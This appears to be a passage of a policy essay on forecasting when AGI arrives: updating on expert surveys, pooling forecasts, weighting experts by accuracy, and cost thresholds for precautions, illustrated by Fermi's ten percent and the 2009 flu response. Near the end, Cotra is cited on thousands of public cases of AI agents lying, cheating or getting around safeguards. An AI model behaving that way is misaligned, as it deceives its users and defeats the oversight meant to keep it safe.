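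*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, casts doubt on whether a layperson can reliably reach a better justified judgement this way. Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. AI researchers are experts in that sense on how present systems work, but nobody has shown the same ability in predicting when AGI will arrive, which is a further reason for doubt.

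Planners can give some weight to both groups instead of choosing one. The remaining question is how much weight each should get.

### What the survey is worth as evidence

Suppose a planner thinks a method is equally likely to fail or succeed, and then learns that most experts doubt it. How far the planner should move depends on how often majorities doubt methods that go on to fail, and how often they doubt methods that go on to succeed. Nobody has measured either rate, so the figures here are only illustrations. If majorities doubt 80% of the failures and 50% of the successes, Bayes' rule puts the chance of failure at

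0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

The planner's estimate of the chance of failure rises by only 12 percentage points, because a majority that doubts half of all successes provides only weak evidence of failure. If majorities doubt only 20% of successes, the chance of failure rises to 80%. The table also shows a planner who is impressed by recent progress and starts from a 30% chance of failure.

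| Share of successes that majorities doubted | Chance of failure, starting from 50% | Chance of failure, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 63% |
| 40% | 67% | 46% |
| 50% | 62% | 41% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% |

The share of successes that majorities doubted is very hard to learn, because a planner would need a list of methods that succeeded and a record of what most experts thought of each one beforehand. The famous cases are a bad substitute because they overrepresent successes that experts had doubted, which makes majorities look more sceptical of good methods than they were. The share of failures that majorities doubted matters less, since even if they doubted every failure, the 62% would only rise to 67%.

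The historical base rate doesn't much narrow down how often experts doubt methods that succeed. It suggested that experts who doubt a method in its current form are right between half and four fifths of the time. If half of all methods fail and majorities of experts doubt 80% of the failures, then they doubt between 20% and 80% of the successes, which is the table's full range.

A planner who starts from the base rate should not then update on the survey. The base rate describes methods that experts doubted, and the survey is the reason for putting current methods in that group, so updating on it would count the same evidence twice.

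### Counting people who share sources

It is tempting to treat each respondent as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that 150 people answered the AAAI's question about scaling, that 114 of them were doubters, and that each person individually doubts 80% of failures and 50% of successes. If their judgements were independent, the answers would favour failure by nearly 900 million to one:

(0.8 ÷ 0.5)¹¹⁴ × (0.2 ÷ 0.5)³⁶ ≈ 900,000,000

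No opinion poll is worth that much. The mistake is in assuming independence, and Goldman shows why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the claim H, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. Their joint belief favours H by the ratio

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | H false)]

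If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert would have been more likely to disagree had the first one been wrong. People meet that condition when they have done their own experiment or checked someone else's reasoning for mistakes.

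Most AI researchers are presumably only partly independent of one another. Their job includes criticising each other's work, but they also read the same papers, see the same test results and hear the same few famous critics. As with the insiders, the 150 respondents' answers may provide only as much evidence as those of a handful of independent people.

Agreement between the two groups is therefore stronger evidence than further agreement within one of them. Hassabis's view that AGI needs a breakthrough or two is an example of agreement between the groups.

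### Why "not enough" does not mean "not soon"

Suppose the sceptics are right that current methods are not enough. AGI could still arrive soon if somebody finds what is missing. Let *q* be the chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI by a given date. Let *r* be the chance that, if they are not, somebody finds the missing idea and develops it into a working system by the same date. The chance of AGI by then is

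P = q + (1 − q) × r

For example, if *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.25, then P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. A planner with these estimates gives current methods a 20% chance of being enough, which is about as sceptical as a typical doubter in the survey, but still has to plan for a 40% chance of AGI.

| | r = 0.10 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| q = 0.2 | 28% | 40% | 60% |
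| q = 0.4 | 46% | 55% | 70% |

The row for *q* = 0 describes someone who is certain that current methods will fall short. For that person P equals *r*, so the forecast depends only on how quickly people find new ideas. Anyone who concludes from "scaling is not enough" that "there is time" is assuming that *r* is low, and the AAAI's question about scaling provides no evidence of that.

There are arguments for both a high and a low *r*. Past waits for a missing idea have ranged from 17 years to none. More researchers, with more money, are looking for new ideas than ever before, and AI increasingly helps with the search. But *r* only applies if current methods have failed, and if they fail after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, AGI is probably harder than it looks today. Investors might also lose patience with AI, including approaches that would have worked.

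When the forecast is split this way, disagreement over whether reasoning models were a new idea shouldn't change P. Someone who counts more techniques as "current" will have a higher *q* and a lower *r*, and these differences should cancel out. In the illustration, *q* = 0.32 and *r* = 0.12 also give a P of about 40%.

It also shows which surveys a planner can combine. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked when machines could do every task or occupation by any method. Answers to that survey and to the Forecasting Research Institute's are estimates of P, whereas the AAAI's question is about *q*. Averaging answers about P with answers about *q* makes no sense, because they forecast different events.

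A planner can use the two kinds of answer together to solve for *r*, which gives a rough estimate of how soon experts expect someone to find the missing idea. The institute's median expert gives AGI about a 40% chance by 2050. If *q* for that year is 20%, *r* must be 25%. If *q* is 10%, *r* is 33%, and if *q* is 30%, *r* is 14%.

### Rules for pooling

Pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule, usually improves accuracy. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts mattered much more than picking the right group.

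As an invented example, suppose outsiders put the chance of AGI by some date at 10% and insiders put it at 60%. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities, which gives 35%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds are 1/9 for the outsiders and 3/2 for the insiders. The square root of their product is about 0.41, which converts to a probability of 29%. Under either rule, a planner who trusts outsiders more can give them more weight, for example four fifths.

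| Rule | Equal weights | Four fifths on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 35% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 16% |

The geometric mean is lower because it is more sensitive to very small probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this as an advantage, since an expert who gives something a tiny chance may have a good reason. In Adamczewski's example, one expert answers 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%. The average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. So many people in the AI Impacts survey gave answers close to 0% or 100% that Adamczewski couldn't use this method.

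*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for plain averaging, partly because the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose outsiders give AGI a 10% chance before 2035, 30% from 2035 to 2060, and 60% later or never, and insiders give 60%, 30% and 10%. The geometric means are 29%, 30% and 29%, which add up to 88%, although one of the three must happen. Logarithmic pooling, the version in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, multiplies the two groups' probabilities for each period, takes the square roots and scales them to add up to 100%. But this puts the chance of AGI before 2035 at 31%, when it would be 29% if the planner had asked only about before and after 2035. Plain averaging gives 35%, 30% and 35%, which add up to 100%, and the chance before 2035 stays at 35% however the later years are divided.

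Each rule is correct in some situation, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show by deriving the right answer for each case and checking it with simulations:

- Averaging is right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Someone who asks about "Cambridge" may mean the one in England or the one in Massachusetts, so the answer is an average over the two.
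- The geometric mean of odds is right when the forecasters are repeating the same evidence, so that a second report should not push the result any further.
- Multiplying the odds is right when the forecasters started from the same view and then saw independent evidence.

Multiplying the two groups' odds can give a result anywhere from below 10% to above 60%, depending on the probability they started from. Each group's odds already include that starting view, so a planner who multiplies them has to divide by the starting odds once. If both groups started from 10%, the outsiders' evidence has not moved them, and the combined probability is the insiders' 60%. A shared starting point of 20% gives 40%, and one of 60% gives the outsiders' 10%. This rule is a poor choice for the AGI dispute because nobody knows what the starting view was and the groups' evidence is far from independent.

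There is also a respectable theoretical case for the geometric rule. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that the rule can match what a Bayesian would conclude from learning other people's opinions. When everyone starts from the same view, averaging can do this only in trivial cases.

Still, averaging seems the better default here. Most of the evidence is public, and the two groups differ mostly in how they extrapolate from it. Either progress will continue roughly as insiders expect or it will run into the obstacles that sceptics describe, and planners don't know which. This is close to the Cambridge case, so the weight on each group is the planner's probability that its way of extrapolating is right. A planner who gives insiders only a one-in-five chance of being right gets 20%, twice the outsiders' estimate.

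Planners should choose each group's weight directly rather than set it by head count. If they pooled the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey with 20 laboratory leaders and counted each person equally, the leaders would get less than 1% of the weight.

In the example, changing the rule moves the result by four to six percentage points, while changing the weights moves it by 13 to 15, so deciding how far to trust each group matters more than many arguments about pooling. But the rule can matter a lot within a group that disagrees as widely as AI researchers do. Adamczewski found that for automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of researchers gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For early dates the average of their answers is higher than the median, because the median doesn't reflect how confident the minority is, so the average is safer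 for someone planning for early AGI. Adamczewski used the median, mainly for convenience, and had very little confidence that it was the better choice.

Using real figures where they exist gives a higher result than the example. The institute's median expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Insiders have not published a comparable number, so this calculation assumes 90%, which someone who expects AGI by 2029 might give. The average is 34% with four fifths of the weight on the panel, and 55% with equal weights. The panel includes some industry leaders, so its 20% isn't purely an outsiders' figure.

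### Weighting people by past accuracy

Planners could also base the weights on how accurate people have been. Roger Cooke developed the best-tested method for doing this, which engineers and public health agencies have used for decades. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how it works.

Analysts ask each expert two sets of questions. The first set covers what the analysts want to know and existing data cannot settle. The second consists of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts do or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. In 2016 inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella, and experts had to estimate how many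 were positive. Each expert gave a central estimate and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number, which was 200.

The analysts then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. If seven out of ten true answers fall outside someone's 90% ranges, that person is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do so badly only about nine times in a million. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and it is included because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones. The analysts multiply the two scores, drop experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and weight the rest in proportion to the product.

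Experts need this kind of checking. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Researchers calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest to see whether they help on new questions. In these tests, weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49, which would be extremely unlikely if the weights made no difference.

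Cooke is testing his own method, so outside checks matter. Robert Clemen ran an early test that left out one question at a time, and performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that this test is biased against his weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight. But leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, so the weighted forecast gives a 68% chance of heads when it is tested on the missing tail. The objection seems sound, and the later tests avoid the problem by holding back about a fifth of the questions.

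Weighting experts by performance has a modest benefit. Cooke and colleagues compared central estimates for 570 quantities. Averaging the experts' best guesses typically produced errors 65% larger than those of the performance-weighted forecast and 46% larger than those of an equally weighted forecast that used the experts' full ranges. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, since the equally weighted forecast's errors were only roughly 13% larger than the performance-weighted forecast's. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, but much more informative.

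This method would be hard to use for AGI because nobody has good calibration questions. A question about salmonella in beef is similar to the other questions food-safety experts answer, but a question about next year's benchmark scores is much less similar to whether current methods will reach AGI by 2040. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty for forecasts of catastrophe, where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

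Past accuracy should still have some effect on the weights. In the earlier example, outsiders gave 10%, insiders gave 60%, and outsiders had four fifths of the weight, so the average was 20%. Suppose that insiders had given recent events three times as high a probability as outsiders did. (This figure is also invented, though the tournament's experts had about that advantage over superforecasters on AI.) Multiplying the insiders' weight by three changes the ratio of insider to outsider weight from 1:4 to 3:4, so insiders now have 43% of the weight and the average rises to 31%. This assumes that their advantage on short-term questions carries over fully to AGI. If it carries over only partly, the average is between 20% and 31%.

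### Whether these numbers are false precision

One could object that this arithmetic gives a false impression of knowledge. The 40% is the product of two guesses, but a minister who reads it in a briefing may assume that someone measured it. Rewording a survey question can also move the answer by decades, and there is no agreed definition of AGI.

The objection is right about giving a single number, so it is better to give a range and say where it came from. A planner who refuses to give any number will still spend some amount on precautions and have to defend it. The usual alternative to numbers is a word such as "unlikely", which is much harder to dispute.

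In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord recommends spreading probability over many years, because experts disagree and the evidence can't settle the matter. Even people known for short timelines do this. Ord says the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, implies a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Quoting only a median year would hide that Kokotajlo considers several very different futures likely. Ord suggests telling policymakers something like "Leading AI forecasters can't rule out it happening before 2030", and then that it will probably happen before 2040.

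A range can also show which disagreements matter. Suppose a planner thinks that *q* and *r* could each be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. (These limits are again only illustrative.) Then P runs from 19% to 64%. That range is very wide, but it rules out the views that AGI by that date is too unlikely to plan for and that it is nearly certain. If a precaution is justified at 19%, the planner can start on it without settling the disagreement over *q* and *r*. If it is justified only above 50%, the planner needs better evidence on whether P is that high.

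In this case it would be evidence about *r*. Moving *r* across its range changes P by 24 percentage points when *q* is 0.2, and moving *q* across its range changes P by about 23 points when *r* is 0.25. The two matter about equally, yet nearly all the public argument is about *q*. A survey could easily ask researchers how soon someone would find the missing piece if scaling turned out not to be enough.

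The ends of the range are also judgements, so a planner should not treat them as a statistical confidence interval. Someone who thinks *r* could be 0.02 will get a lower range and should say so. Their disagreement with the planner is then at least about a specific number, and the two can compare their reasons.

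## How to choose precautions under that probability

A planner who can only narrow the chance of AGI by some date to between 19% and 64% can still decide about most precautions. Each precaution is worth taking if the probability is above its own threshold, and many thresholds lie outside that range.

### The threshold

Suppose that a precaution costs C, that AGI would cause a loss of L if nobody took the precaution, and that the precaution would avert a share e of that loss. The planner pays C whether or not AGI arrives, but gains e × L only if it does. If p is the probability of AGI, the expected gain is p × e × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

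p > C ÷ (e × L)

If L is 100 and e is 0.2, the precaution averts a loss of 20. Its threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, if it costs 1, and 25% if it costs 5. The figures could be in billions of pounds or any other unit that measures both costs and losses.

L is the average harm across the ways AGI could turn out. If AGI had a one-in-ten chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and otherwise caused none, L would be 100. Doubts about whether AGI would be dangerous therefore affect L rather than p, which reflects doubts about whether current methods will work.

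In the invented pooling example, outsiders gave AGI a 10% chance and insiders gave it 60%. The table shows what each group would conclude about four measures that each avert a loss of 20. The last column gives the weight on insiders above which the weighted average of the two probabilities exceeds the threshold.

| Cost | Threshold | Outsiders (10%) | Insiders (60%) | Weight on insiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
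| 1 | 5% | Worth taking | Worth taking | None |
| 5 | 25% | Not worth taking | Worth taking | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | Not worth taking | Worth taking | 80% |
| 15 | 75% | Not worth taking | Not worth taking | No weight is enough |

The weight a planner gives to the sceptical majority matters only for measures with thresholds between 10% and 60%. Both groups should accept the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive one. If the probability by 2039 is 20%, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, and insiders are assumed to put it at 90%, the measure with a 25% threshold is justified once insiders get about 7% of the weight.

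The share of the loss that a precaution averts matters as much as the probability of AGI. If a measure costs 1 and would avert 20% of a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the probability of AGI is above 5%. If it would avert only 2% of the loss, the probability would have to be above 50%. Disagreements about a proposed AI law are often about whether the law would work, even when they seem to be about when AGI will arrive.

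### Side effects, lead time and the value of waiting

The simple formula holds only if a precaution is useless without AGI and does no harm. Many precautions are useful even without AGI. If a precaution brings a benefit B whether or not AGI arrives, its threshold falls to (C − B) ÷ (e × L). A precaution that costs 5 and brings a benefit of 4 has the same 5% threshold as one that costs 1 and has no such benefit. If B is larger than C, the precaution is worth taking at any probability.

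If a measure does harm, the probability of AGI needed to justify it rises. A measure that costs 1 and does 2 units of damage has a threshold of 15%. If a measure would make AGI itself more dangerous, e is negative and no probability of AGI can justify it.

Lead time changes which probability belongs in the formula, because a precaution has to be ready before AGI arrives. Suppose the chance that AGI arrives is 10% in the next five years, 15% in the five years after that, and another 15% in the following five. If a precaution takes five years to prepare and the planner starts now, it will be ready for the last two periods, which total 30%. If the planner starts in five years, it will be ready only for the last period, which is 15%. A precaution with a threshold of 25% is therefore justified if started now but not if started in five years, so postponing a slow precaution can amount to rejecting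 it.

Oddly, much of the justification for slow precautions comes from sceptics, who think AGI is fairly far away. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 has little reason to begin a ten-year project, except to limit harm that comes later, while someone who expects it in 2045 has a much better reason.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the planner expects to learn something. Take the measure that costs 5 and averts a loss of 20, and suppose that the planner trusts both groups equally, so that p is 35%. Acting now is worth 0.35 × 20 − 5 = 2. Now suppose that a year's wait would show which group was right. The planner would then adopt the measure only if it was the insiders. If the delay reduces the averted loss from 20 to 16, waiting is worth

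0.5 × (0.6 × 16 − 5) = 2.3

which is slightly better than acting now. If the delay reduces it to 14, waiting is worth only 1.7. A year rarely settles a question this neatly, so real planners should usually put a lower value on waiting.

Acting now with the option to cancel later is often better still. If the planner could cancel after a year and recover 4 of the 5 units, acting now would be worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 1 = 3. Planners should therefore be willing to accept extra expense for a contract they can cancel or a law that expires. Irreversibility is also a reason to act now, since nobody can correct a mistake that leads to human extinction.

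### Fermi's ten percent

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but spent years failing to find an element that would sustain one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalls seeing at once that the fragments should give off neutrons, and that enough neutrons would make a chain reaction and a bomb possible. He expected a war with Germany and wanted physicists to keep the subject secret.

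Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had thought of the same possibility and was already discussing it with colleagues. Szilard asked another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, to persuade Fermi to stop. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a remote chance of dying, and that it was ten percent, he would get excited about it.

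Rabi did not dispute Fermi's number. He objected to the word "remote" because it suggested they could ignore the possibility, and whether they could depended on how bad the outcome would be. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

The physicists considered two measures with very different costs. One was an experiment to see whether uranium released neutrons. Szilard's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that it would work before giving him money. A less wealthy inventor friend lent him $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's ten percent estimate was enough to justify the experiment, since a ten percent chance of early warning of a possible bomb was worth $2,000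 if the warning itself was worth more than $20,000.

The other measure was secrecy, and it failed. Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot in France to propose that nobody publish. The Columbia physicists asked a journal to hold back their own papers, and Fermi, who disagreed, went along with the majority. After Joliot's team published, Szilard still wanted to hold out, but Fermi saw no point. The head of the department decided to publish everything, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a pledge of secrecy. Secrecy could avert a loss only if every capable group took part, so its effectiveness was much more doubtful than the experiment's.

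People retell this story because the possibility Fermi put at ten percent came true, so, like other famous cases, it is unrepresentative. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which uses the exchange to discuss AI, cautions against applying its lesson to every remote possibility. It also says Fermi reconsidered after Rabi's reply, whereas Szilard remembered that he and Fermi differed throughout. The case is good evidence that a ten percent chance of disaster justifies a cheap test, but it gives much less support to expensive measures.

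### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States. The British government had spent years preparing for a pandemic of bird flu, which it expected to be far deadlier. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response, reported that the plans allowed for up to 132 million doses of vaccine. The worst-case estimate had been 65,000 British deaths, according to the Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, but the known total was 457.

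Many people thought the response excessive. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Flynn accused health authorities of wasting large sums, distorting their priorities and frightening people without good reason. He also feared that the public would ignore their advice when a worse disease came. The assembly endorsed the criticism by 60 votes to 1 (CIDRAP News, *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response*, 2010). Hine, however, judged the British response "proportionate and effective".

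The threshold formula helps show what they disagreed about. Suppose, for illustration, that the measures would have prevented 30% of the deaths in the worst case and that the government valued each life at £1 million. In that case, the measures would have averted a loss of £19.5 billion. They cost £1.2 billion, so they were worthwhile if the chance of the worst case was above about 6%. David Williams (2010), writing for Public Finance, reported that the government had spent about £655 million of the £1.2 billion before the pandemic. When the virus appeared, the government only had to decide whether to spend the remaining £545 million, for which the threshold was about 3%.

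The 457 deaths can't show whether the chance was above or below 3%. *We should not be complacent about our population-based public health response* points out that the virus was mild enough for things to go well without an effective response, so the outcome is poor evidence for or against the response's quality. The virus still killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people worldwide in its first year, four fifths of them under 65, according to an official American estimate cited in *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*.

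Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, argue for judging the decisions by what officials knew at the time. Governments ordered vaccine on the assumption that most people would need two doses. Trials later showed that one was enough for everybody except younger children, which roughly halved the number of doses needed and left a surplus. A World Health Organization adviser told Flynn that he preferred a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine to a severe one with too little.

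The critics had a better argument about what happened after the virus turned out to be mild. Flynn asked why the WHO had kept its highest alert level. Several European countries had signed "sleeping contracts" for vaccine, which took effect as soon as the WHO declared a pandemic. By then, the WHO's criteria for a pandemic did not require the disease to be severe. Britain's contracts were hard to get out of, and The Independent reported that they left over 20 million unused doses. Hine, who mostly praised the response, observed that officials in an emergency tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. The alternative is to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches.

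The vaccine also shows that a precaution can take months to arrive and can cause harm. Britain began vaccinating on 21 October, six months after the first cases, and in many northern countries most of the doses arrived after the autumn and winter wave had peaked. In August 2010 doctors in Finland and Sweden noticed that children who had received one of the vaccines, Pandemrix, were developing narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* cites an earlier English study that found a 14-fold increase in risk among people under 19, or about 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses. More than 30 million Europeans had received Pandemrix. The risk to each child was small, but planners could not have accounted for it in 2009.

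Anyone who uses thresholds should expect many false alarms. If a planner takes 20 unrelated precautions, each against a disaster with a 5% chance, about 19 of the disasters won't happen. All 20 decisions may have been correct, but about 19 will look wasteful to the public. Planners can limit the damage to their reputation by publishing the probability beforehand. Leung and Nicoll similarly advise officials to distinguish the possibilities that deserve preparation from the most likely outcome.

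### The case for restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this use of probabilities altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses that look like measurements. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a theory, and their estimates differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at almost zero.

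Narayanan and Kapoor also show that track records can't identify who is right. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the other would score better. A forecaster could therefore say 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and their record would look just as good.

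This argument mainly challenges estimates of L, not the probability of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of well-defined AI milestones, but they think AGI is not well defined. Disagreement about L is also much larger than disagreement about the probability of AGI, on which the outsiders and insiders in the earlier example differed only sixfold. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. If two planners used those figures as the chance that AGI would cause a disaster costing 1,000, one would set L at 250 and the other at 1. Given a measure that costs 1 and averts a fifth of the loss, the first planner would adopt it if the probability of AGI were above 2%, while the second would reject it even if AGI were certain.

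If extinction counts as an infinite loss, L is infinite, so every threshold is zero and any measure that might help is required. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Planners can avoid this problem by checking whether a measure is still justified when L is large but finite, such as a loss that governments already plan for.

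Lohn proposes assessing the strength of the evidence for a disaster separately from the strength of the evidence against one. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, since one side is known to have a star. The evidence against it is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. A forecaster might still estimate the probability at 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. A 25% chance of disaster can likewise come from good evidence or from almost complete ignorance. In the second case, money is probably best spent on testing and research, which are like looking at the hidden sides.

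Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates and would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader commented on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, because they think a democratic state should not do so on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before requiring licenses for AI models than before paying for tests, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

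The other main worry in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is concentrated power. The essay discusses "nonproliferation", meaning measures that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for building models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, many products will depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model will affect every product that uses it. Fewer independent researchers will be able to look for flaws. The protection could also disappear suddenly if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

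*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restrictions on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and the paper estimates that rivals catch up with the best models within months. It favors investing in resilience instead, such as helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. But it concedes that limits on access may help in the short run, and that well-designed tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, which may be very useful even if they get only a few months, provided they use them.

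Other critics think that attention to catastrophe leads to neglect of people whom AI is harming now. *AI Risks* (2023) mentions biased policing and hiring systems that mark down CVs with feminine wording. Ball (2026) makes the charge in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and also thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. This objection is about opportunity cost. If the officials and money that a precaution requires could otherwise prevent present harm worth 3, then the precaution costs 3 even if its budget is only 1, and its threshold rises from 5% to 15%. The objection is strong against measures that help only with AGI, but weak against incident reports, which would record a biased hiring system as well as a dangerous agent.

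*AI Risks* also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects the greatest dangers to develop gradually enough for people to change course. If he is right, waiting does little harm as long as the warning comes early enough for people to carry out whatever response they choose.

### What science's standards of proof would cost

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) answers the demand for firmer evidence by comparing science to a court. Judges exclude hearsay because a system that admitted it would be easy to abuse, even though a rumour about where the defendant was can be informative. Science likewise excludes arguments that might persuade a careful individual, which makes its conclusions trustworthy but slow to arrive. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and by Cotra's reckoning scientists took about 80 years to reach a consensus.

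Cotra thinks a similar delay over AI could kill us. The field changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed the tasks they submitted to avoid the risk of having to work without AI.

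She strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but has more sympathy with their essay than most people who share her fears do. She accepts that arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that society is right to treat speculative claims differently from established ones. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. She also doubts that the evidence on AI will ever be nearly as good as the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

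Her solution is to produce evidence faster. Researchers can now study real AI agents instead of arguing about imaginary ones, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards. She hopes that a consensus good enough for technical standards can form in time. This is more a hope than a forecast, but it gives planners a strong reason to fund tests and incident reports early. These measures give some protection themselves, and they produce the evidence that governments would want before adopting anything more expensive.

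Dan Williams reaches a similar position from the sceptics' side. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he counts the claim that machines will transform the world within a few years among the most extraordinary. But he thinks a responsible sceptic must accept that AI is improving quickly and must not assume that human abilities have a mysterious source that machines could never copy. He also cites METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, with AI itself probably causing most of the acceleration.

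According to Williams, the best sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. If those arguments are right, AI will speed up AI research less, superintelligence will be patchier and weaker, and society will change more gradually than enthusiasts expect. A sceptic who accepts Williams's view has a reason to delay some precautions, but hardly a reason to reject them for good. Even delay may be a mistake for precautions that take a long time to prepare.

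### Sorting the measures

Reliable figures for costs and lead times are scarce, so the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Useful without AGI | Lead time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Low | Yes | Months | Begin now |
| Incident reporting | Low | Yes | Months if voluntary, years if compulsory | Begin now |
| Securing models against theft and misuse | Moderate, high against governments | Yes | Months to years | Begin now, then strengthen |
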